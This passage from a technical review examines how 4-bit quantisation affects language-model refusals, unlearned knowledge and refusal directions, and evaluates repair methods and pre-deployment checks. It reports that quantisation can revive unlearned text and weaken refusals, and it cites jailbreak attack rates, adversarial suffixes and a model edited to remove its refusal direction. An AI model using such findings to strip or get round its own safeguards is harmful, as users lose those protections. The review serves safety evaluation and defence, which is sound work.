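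Kadadekar defined safety-associated neurons as the 5% in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts in the original model. This definition is correlational, since a neuron can respond to harmful prompts without affecting whether the model refuses. The extra rounding error in these neurons may also have little to do with safety. A neuron with unusually large weights would tend to show large activation differences between prompts, and its coarser quantisation grid would also produce a larger rounding error. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing these neurons with equally active ones that respond similarly to both kinds of prompt.

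### Danger recognition before the answer

A protocol from July 2026 measures whether a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones before it writes anything. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, take the activations at the last token of the prompt and process them in three steps:

1. At each layer, a tool called the Jacobian lens ranks the words that the activations make the model ready to say. It does this by estimating how a small change at that layer would carry through to the final one.
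2. The software counts how many of the top 100 tokens belong to a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous".
3. It adds up the counts from all layers to give the prompt a score.

SafetyAUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means that the score cannot distinguish them. The test used 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. A separate grader scored the models' written replies to the harmful prompts. The 4-bit copies used NF4, and the study did not include GPTQ:

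| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit → 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |

At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by no more than 0.001 in these four models. At 4 bits, SafetyAUC fell noticeably only in the smallest model, but that model gave slightly fewer harmful replies.

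A second score counts words associated with compliance, such as "sure" and "step". At 4 bits, this score shifted towards harmful prompts in all four models. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this shift the main vulnerability of quantised models and suggest that their protocol could detect damage before it affects the replies. Their results do not yet support this, because harmful replies did not increase in any of the models. Words such as "provide" also occur in polite refusals, and Gemma's compliance score leaned towards harmful prompts even at 16 bits, when it refused 96% of them. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe the scores as correlational.

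### How refusals can fall while the direction survives

In Kadadekar's tests, Llama-3.2-1B refused far less often after GPTQ, but its refusal direction hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the switch from Ollama to Transformers caused much of the drop in refusals. The switch could not have affected the directions, because Kadadekar measured them all in Transformers.

If GPTQ did cause the drop, the effect could lie in something that cosine similarity does not measure. Suppose that a model refuses when an activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 5. In this invented example, quantisation either shrinks all the components or shifts them:

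| | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference | Similarity to original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Components shrink by 40% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Components fall by 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 6 | 1 |

In both quantised cases, the average harmful request no longer triggers a refusal, although the similarity is perfect. The shift also leaves the length of the refusal vector unchanged, so to detect the shift a researcher would have to compare the harmful and harmless averages separately, each before and after quantisation.

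Varshney's results give some evidence of shrinkage, since the component along the original direction was about 7% smaller on average in the 4-bit model. That would lower the 8 in the example to about 7.5, which could overturn only refusals that were already close to the threshold. Kadadekar suggests measuring the length of the direction in future work.

Measuring the error along the refusal direction would be more informative than similarity alone. Xu and colleagues measured this for a 3-bit key-value cache. The error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, mostly because Qwen's overall error was larger. Qwen's refusals collapsed under cache quantisation. The result covers two models at different layers and does not involve rounded weights, so it cannot explain the GPTQ results.

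The damage could also occur in later layers, which turn the signal into words. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) found a similar effect with a harmless preference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to name the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, without changing the output layer. Rounding only that layer to 3 bits lowered the figure to about 42%, although the layers that had learned the preference were intact. Prosvirnin and colleagues also report that restoring the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour. They chose these layers using the refusal direction, not the danger-recognition scores.

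Refusals may also depend heavily on the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that standard safety training mostly affects these opening tokens. A small error in these tokens could start a compliant answer even if the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the idea that a model can represent harm while complying, since it found internal signs of harm that grew clearer as a harmful answer continued.

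Kadadekar's entropy result does not rule this out, because a model that assigns 90% probability to a refusal opening and 10% to a compliant one has the same entropy as a model that assigns them 10% and 90%. Comparing these probabilities before and after GPTQ would be a better test.

One direction may not capture everything that matters for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions that share a common core. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found one direction for judging a request harmful and another for refusing it. Quantisation could therefore preserve the direction a researcher measures but disturb another.

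### Whether rounding erases safety training

Another hypothesis is that safety training changes the weights so little that 4-bit rounding erases the change. Rounding does hide a change to a single weight if the old and new values round to the same level, as Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, state formally. With *N* bits, a common formula for the distance between levels is

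Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.24, the step is 0.03 at 4 bits and about 0.002 at 8 bits.

Fine-tuning can change weights by far less than a 4-bit quantisation step. In Masud and Shefa's panda model, the fine-tuning change had an L2 norm of about 5.7 across roughly 6.5 billion weights, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.00007 per weight. Even a small 4-bit step of 0.005 is about 70 times larger.

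Rounding concentrates the small changes from fine-tuning in a few weights, which adds noise but preserves the overall change. Suppose 100 weights are spread evenly between two rounding boundaries 0.03 apart, and fine-tuning raises each by 0.0003. On average, 99 of them round to the same level as before, while one crosses a boundary and its rounded value rises by 0.03. The total increase is therefore 0.03, the same as without rounding.

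Masud and Shefa measured this directly for NF4 and HQQ, another 4-bit method that needs no calibration data. They quantised both the original and the fine-tuned model and found that more than 99% of the fine-tuning change remained along its original direction, but the model's behaviour still changed. HQQ raised the probability of "panda" to between 61% and 67%, and NF4 lowered it to between 28% and 30%, although their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%.

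To find out why, they shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights, moving each error to a different weight without changing its size. Depending on the shuffle, the preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength, relative to control models. This is causal evidence that the arrangement of the errors matters as well as their size. GPTQ arranges its errors to suit the calibration text, so these results can't be used to predict which way it would shift a model's preference.

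Refusals may be more stable than this preference because safety training uses explicit examples. The panda model had learned from number sequences written by another model that liked pandas, and these never mentioned the animal. When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that openly expressed the preference, neither 4-bit method changed the preference's strength by more than about 4%. However, training on this text lasted nine steps instead of 342, so the size of the weight change could explain the models' stability.

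### Unlearned knowledge that returns

The best evidence that GPTQ can undo training comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied several unlearning methods and then quantised the models. With methods also designed to preserve other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after plain 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

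On a set of news articles, they also tested AWQ and GPTQ. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the text they should have forgotten, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Unlearning method | Full precision | Plain 4-bit rounding | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other predictions | 14.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
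| Negative preference optimisation, with training on text to keep | 0.3 | 33.2 | 30.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with a penalty for changing other predictions | 16.6 | 34.1 | 32.8 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and negative preference optimisation trains it to treat that text as a bad answer. A 4-bit copy of the original model, before unlearning, scored 34.2, so applying GPTQ to the unlearned model restored most of what that copy could recall. A model that had never trained on the articles scored 18.5 at 4 bits. AWQ gave similar results to GPTQ.

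Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the weight changes made by unlearning. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, at least ten times lower than in ordinary training, so most weights round to the same values as before. They add that a weight must change by more than a full step to round differently, which is too strict, because a tiny change is enough for a weight near a rounding boundary. The panda result suggests that much of the change may instead survive, with rounding noise disrupting its effect. Measuring how much of an unlearning change survives GPTQ would help decide between these explanations.

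Larger and more concentrated changes to the model can prevent the recovery. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the most relevant parts of the model, one method's score on the Harry Potter books at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to 0. With another method, these changes badly damaged the model's truthfulness and factual knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) describe newer methods whose effects largely survive 4-bit quantisation.

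Refusals may not behave like unlearned text, because a model's main safety training probably changes the weights more than a light unlearning step does. The 7- and 8-billion-weight models that Al Hakim and colleagues tested lost very few of their English refusals after 4-bit GPTQ, which suggests that this quantisation does not routinely erase safety training.

Rounding can also weaken a change that made a model less safe. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. Converting it to NF4 restored some of the internal signal, raising its SafetyAUC from 0.593 to 0.679, possibly because rounding disrupted the edit. But the model behaved almost as unsafely as before. Its harmful replies fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, and a phrase matcher found no refusals at either precision.

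## Experiments that try to restore refusals

Several methods make quantised models refuse more harmful requests, but none has yet reversed a large loss of refusals in an ordinary 4-bit GPTQ model. Most of the experiments used other quantisation methods. They are still useful evidence about why quantised models lose refusals, because the researchers changed something in the model and then checked whether its refusals came back.

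Training a model to refuse more will raise its refusal rate whatever lowered it, so a successful repair does not by itself show what went wrong. A repair that only undoes rounding damage should bring the model close to the full-precision original, so if the model ends up much safer than the original, something else must have changed too.

### Keeping some weights in 16 bits

Critical Weight Protection, which Al Hakim and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps the weights that matter most for safety and fairness in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. It gives each weight *θ* a safety score:

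*S*(*θ*) = *I*_safe(*θ*) − *β* *I*_gen(*θ*)

Each *I* is the squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, averaged over 128 examples. A high value means a small change in the weight would noticeably change the loss. The examples for *I*_safe come from AdvBench, and those for *I*_gen are ordinary instructions. With *β* = 1, weights that matter more for safety than for general ability get the highest scores. A similar score for fairness uses pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and the method ranks the weights by the sum of the two scores.

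By default, the method protects 60% of the weights by keeping them at 16 bits. The average is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 9.8 gigabytes, compared with 3.5 if every weight were stored in 4 bits. An ordinary 8-bit copy would need only 7 gigabytes, and its rounding errors are usually small enough to leave refusals almost unchanged.

The main tests used AWQ. The largest effects were on the Korean and Arabic requests in MultiJail:

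| Model and language | Safe replies, full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

In every row, the protected copy gave more safe replies than the original model, so the method did more than undo rounding damage. The gain is especially hard to explain for Llama, whose share of safe Korean replies rose 51 points above the original's, although only 26% of the original's replies had been unsafe. Unsafe replies can account for at most about half of that gain, and the rest must have come from replies that had been unnatural or irrelevant. Keeping weights at their original values cannot improve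 a model's Korean, so either the protected copy gave simpler answers, such as stock refusals, or something else in the set-up had changed, such as the prompt format.

Protecting fewer weights made little difference to Llama's English results. On Do-Not-Answer, the rate of harmful replies was 4.3% with 60% of the weights protected and 4.8% with 20%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary AWQ and 6.1% for the original model. Protecting 20% reduced the average to 6.4 bits per weight, but accuracy on SafetyBench fell to 73.8%, below the 75.9% of ordinary AWQ.

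Al Hakim and colleagues also ran a small test with GPTQ on Qwen2.5-7B. Protection raised SafetyBench accuracy from 78.1% to 80.7%, about the same as the original model's 80.4%. On HEx-PHI, harmful replies fell from 45 to 41 out of 300 requests, compared with 38 for the original model. The difference of four replies could be due to chance. The test did not include Korean or Arabic, the languages in which GPTQ had done the most damage to this model.

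A similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, who developed Q-resafe, came closer to matching the full-precision model. They kept safety-critical weights of AWQ models in 16 bits and tested replies to harmful requests under different sampling settings. At the setting where AWQ did worst, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 25.1% of requests at full precision, 42.4% with AWQ and 25.0% with the critical weights restored. Across six settings, the repaired model's rate stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the original's for Llama-2-7B and within 0.8 points for Gemma-7B.

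This is good evidence that rounding caused those losses in AWQ, but not that the selected weights are especially important for safety. If the experiment protected 60% of the weights, Q-resafe's default, protecting a random 60% would also have removed about 60% of the squared rounding error. On the decision-margin account, that would increase a refusal's margin from 2 standard deviations, for example, to 3.2, and reduce its chance of flipping from 2.3% to 0.08%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights for comparison would show how much the selection adds.

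### Changing what the quantiser minimises

GPTQ minimises the error in each layer's outputs, regardless of how that error affects refusals. Two newer methods add a term meant to preserve or restore safety.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, compare the quantised model with both the chat model and the pretrained model it came from. Their method minimises

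*L* = KL(chat ‖ quantised) − *α* KL(pretrained ‖ quantised)

The first term pulls the quantised model towards the chat model, using only the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities. The second term pushes the quantised model away from the pretrained model, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and pretrained models. The main experiments set *α* to 0.75.

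The method learns rotations and scalings that make the weights and activations easier to round, rather than training the weights directly. It uses the identity *Wx* = (*WT*)(*T*⁻¹*x*), and GPTQ then rounds the transformed weights. Unlike ordinary GPTQ, the software also rounds the activations to 4 bits. Without any transformation, this format raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 7.2 to 60.8, so the results come from a much harsher setting than weight-only GPTQ.

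Adding the second term raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SafetyBench from 57.5% to 60.1%, compared with 62.6% at full precision. The gain was 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Llama-3.1's perplexity rose only slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41, and optimising Llama-2-7B took 26 minutes instead of 22.

The 2.6-point gain for Llama-3.1 probably overstates the benefit, because Wee and colleagues chose the best settings using the same benchmark. The score was 58.1% with *α* at 0.5 and 59.0% with *α* at 1. SafetyBench scores are also a poor guide to refusals. Wee and colleagues plot attack success on AdvBench for only one model, Qwen2-7B, where their method did best.

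The second term can also push the quantised model past the chat model. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% in the pretrained model, 2% in the chat model and *q* in the quantised model. Leaving aside the rescaling within each set of 500 tokens, this token contributes

(0.02 − 0.75 × 0.10) log(1/*q*) = −0.055 log(1/*q*)

to the loss. That amount keeps falling as *q* approaches zero, so nothing in the formula makes it stop at 2%. Wee and colleagues argue that with *α* = 1 and the full vocabulary, the loss is lowest when the quantised model matches the chat model, but the same calculation shows that it has no lower limit. In their own test of that version, perplexity rose to 69,031. Restricting the loss to selected tokens kept it at 8.43.

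Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, work with activations instead of token probabilities. At each layer of the original aligned model, they train a simple classifier, with weights *w* and offset *b*, to separate harmful from harmless requests. The quantiser then uses a different loss for each kind of request:

- For harmless requests, it minimises the error in the layer's output, much as GPTQ does.
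- For harmful requests, it minimises *λ* log(1 + exp(−(*w* · *ĥ* + *b*))), where *ĥ* is the quantised activation and *λ* sets the strength of the term. This loss falls as the activation moves further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

The method builds on OmniQuant, which learns how to scale the activations and where to clip the weights. Standard GPTQ has no such learned settings, so using this objective with it would require changing the algorithm.

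Tan and colleagues used Q-realign to repair damage caused by fine-tuning rather than by quantisation. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. The model then gave harmful replies to 44.2% of AdvBench requests. Q-realign reduced this to 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the arrangement closest to GPTQ, the rate was 13.6%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 45.4%. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, only 2.9% of replies were harmful, but the model had become incoherent and its MMLU accuracy was 28.4%.

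The experiment shows that a quantiser's objective can greatly change how often a model refuses, even without retraining the weights. It also supports the idea that a model can keep most of what it needs to refuse after its behaviour has changed. The repair took Tan and colleagues only about 40 minutes for a 7B model on a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. But an ordinary GPTQ model that refuses less often may have a different problem, and nobody has shown that moving its activations in this way would fix it.

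### Patching the model after quantisation

Q-resafe's main version trains the quantised model to prefer the original's answers. For each prompt, the full-precision model writes an answer *y*⁺ and the quantised model writes *y*⁻. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then minimises

−log σ(*β* log [*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻)])

where *π* gives the probability of an answer under the patched model, *π*₀ gives it under the quantised model before patching, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the patch makes the original's answer more likely relative to the quantised model's answer.

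Q-resafe applies this training only to the weights with the highest safety scores. Each score is the absolute value of the product of a weight and its gradient. Q-resafe recalculates the scores during training and converts the corrections to the model's low-precision format.

Chen and colleagues tested the patch on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, but not with GPTQ. The table shows the attack success rate for 4-bit models on AdvBench after one pass through harmless conversations. All three comparison methods fine-tune the model as part of quantisation:

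| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, without fine-tuning | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 10.1% |

The patched models came close to the originals with no obvious loss of quality. On MT-Bench, the patched Llama scored 7.14 out of 10, and the original scored 6.65.

Much of the damage that Q-resafe repaired probably came from fine-tuning. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are much smaller, Llama's attack success rate was still about 42% with QLoRA, 17% with AQLM and 15% with LLM-QAT, all within 2 points of the 4-bit rates. Fine-tuning the full-precision model on the same harmless conversations would show how much of the damage occurs without quantisation.

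Most of Q-resafe's reduction in attack success seems to come from preference training rather than from choosing which weights to update. For a QLoRA model, applying DPO, a form of preference training, to all the weights gave an attack success rate of 2.4%, the same as Q-resafe. Updating only selected weights mainly saved time, reducing training from 3.8 to 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. Training only on examples of good answers, without comparing them with worse ones, left the rate at 26.9%.

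Updating fewer weights made the repair less effective. The attack success rate was 1.8% when Q-resafe updated 60% of the weights, 5.5% at 40% and 13.9% at 20%. This is evidence against the idea that a small set of damaged weights causes all of the lost refusals, unless the safety score is poor at finding them. The results also show that a 4-bit model can refuse reliably despite having only 16 levels.

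Chhabra and Khalili propose a much smaller change, which strengthens the refusal direction without further training. At one layer, they replace each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream with

*W*′ = *W* + *α* *r* *rᵀ* *W*

where *r* is the refusal direction of the original model. If *r* has length 1, an *α* of 0.01 makes the matrix's output 1% larger along that direction and leaves it unchanged at right angles to it. They used 0.01 and 0.02 for the two kinds of matrix.

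The edit was tested only on pruned models. In one pruned copy of Llama-2-7B, it reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 24% to about 14%, a relative reduction of 41%. The rate for the unpruned original was 9%. Accuracy on five general tests changed by no more than 2 points. The most badly damaged copy improved much less. Its compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 60% to about 48%, compared with 16% for the original.

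This edit would be a useful experiment on GPTQ models because quantisation hardly changes their refusal directions. If GPTQ had weakened the signal along the refusal direction, strengthening it should bring refusals back. If refusals did not return, the cause could be a constant shift or a problem in later layers. A researcher would need to keep the edited layer in 16 bits, since a 1% change is often smaller than a 4-bit rounding step.

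### Choosing the calibration text

Chen and colleagues also tested how harmful examples affect methods that train the model during quantisation. They used examples from AdvBench in which a harmful request had a compliant answer, and trained for five passes:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Attack success after 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 77.4% | 81.9% |
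| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 71.2% | 93.8% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| Q-resafe, 4-bit | 13.5% | 14.1% |

The full-precision model also lost most of its refusals, so training on harmful answers caused much of the damage. In a related test, ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to obey every instruction had a similar effect.

These results do not apply directly to GPTQ, which uses the calibration text only to measure activations and does not train the model to produce it. If the text contains a harmful request and a compliant answer, GPTQ is designed to preserve what the original model computes when processing them. That includes any internal signal that the request is harmful, so such text could help preserve refusals.

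Poorly chosen calibration text could still harm a GPTQ model by leaving out some activations. Ten short examples might contain 2,000 tokens, fewer than the 4,096 input channels of a typical layer. Many combinations of inputs would then never appear, and only damping would limit how far GPTQ could move the weights applied to them.

The closest evidence on calibrating for refusals comes from pruning. Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. Like GPTQ, Wanda measures activations on sample text without training on it. They pruned half of the weights using either general instructions or harmful requests paired with refusals:

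| Model | Calibration text | Complied with plain requests | Complied with an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None (original) | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | General instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | None (original) | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | General instructions | 4% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 1% | 4% |

Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the increase in successful suffix attacks for both models. But Llama-2's accuracy on a science exam was 36.0% with refusals as the calibration text, compared with 40.5% with general instructions, and it also did worse on three of the other four tests. The calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, so the benefit might be smaller for other kinds of request.

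A sensible experiment would calibrate GPTQ on a mixture of ordinary text and refusals, in the model's chat format. It should repeat the calibration with several samples of the same size and test the model on harmful requests from a different source than the calibration data.

### Direct attacks and harmless requests

None of these studies ran a new PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN or GCG search against a repaired model:

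| Repair | Tested with GPTQ? | Tests on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Weight Protection | One model | Plain requests and varied sampling |
| Contrastive alignment loss | Yes, with 4-bit activations | Plain requests, on one model |
| Q-realign | No | Plain requests |
| Q-resafe | No | Plain requests, varied sampling and a prompt demanding obedience |
| Refusal-direction edit | No, pruned models only | Plain requests, varied sampling and ready-made suffixes |

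For the refusal-direction edit, Chhabra and Khalili prepared several suffixes in advance and used the best three, because searching for new ones would have taken too much computation. These results do not show how well the models would resist an attack aimed directly at them, since a repair might block the old prompts and still leave many new ones that an attacker could find.

The studies also did not test whether repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. In tests of general quality, a judge preferred the answers of each model with Critical Weight Protection to those of an older OpenAI model at least as often as it had preferred the full-precision model's answers. That rules out widespread refusal of ordinary instructions, but a model could still refuse more questions about medicines, historical weapons or computer security.

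Over-refusal is a particular risk for methods that can make a model refuse more than it originally did. Q-realign's classifier learns from clearly harmful requests and everyday instructions, so it may classify a harmless question about poisons as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction could also make a model refuse borderline but harmless requests.

### Filters around the model

A filter can block harmful requests before they reach the model or check its answers before the user sees them. Quantising the model does not change a separate filter, so the filter can catch some of the failures that quantisation causes. Kumar and colleagues reported that such a filter made jailbreaks less successful, but they tested their own company's product. Independent tests would be more convincing, especially if the attacker could adapt to the filter.

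Filters do not restore the model's own refusals, and they can block harmless requests. A company that relies on a filter should therefore test the model with and without it, to learn what would happen if the filter failed.

### Checks before deploying a 4-bit model

If a 4-bit model fails a safety test, trying an 8-bit version is simpler than any of these repairs. If memory rules that out, another 4-bit method may preserve refusals better for that model. The evidence supports these checks before anyone deploys a 4-bit copy:

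- Run the original and the 4-bit copy in the same software, with the same chat format and sampling settings. Without this comparison, Kadadekar's large drops in refusal could have come partly from a change of software.
- Test the exact file that people will use, and repeat the tests after any change to the calibration text, group size or quantisation program. Each change can produce different weights and therefore different failures.
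- Compare the answers request by request, counting refusals gained as well as lost. If none of 300 refusals disappears, the true loss rate for similar requests is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence.
- Include role-play and persuasion prompts as well as plain requests, in every language the model will serve. Plain English requests may have such wide margins that they hide a weakness elsewhere.
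- Label incoherent answers separately from refusals and compliance, and have people check a sample of the labels, because phrase matching can miss most of a model's refusals.
- Attack the 4-bit copy directly, with the same number of attempts as for the original. Include a method such as PAIR that needs no gradients, because replayed prompts and failed gradient searches can both make a model look safer than it is.
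- Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, particularly after a repair, and compare the refusals with the original's.
- If the developer used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, test for that knowledge again at 4 bits, since GPTQ has brought back most of the text that some models had unlearned.
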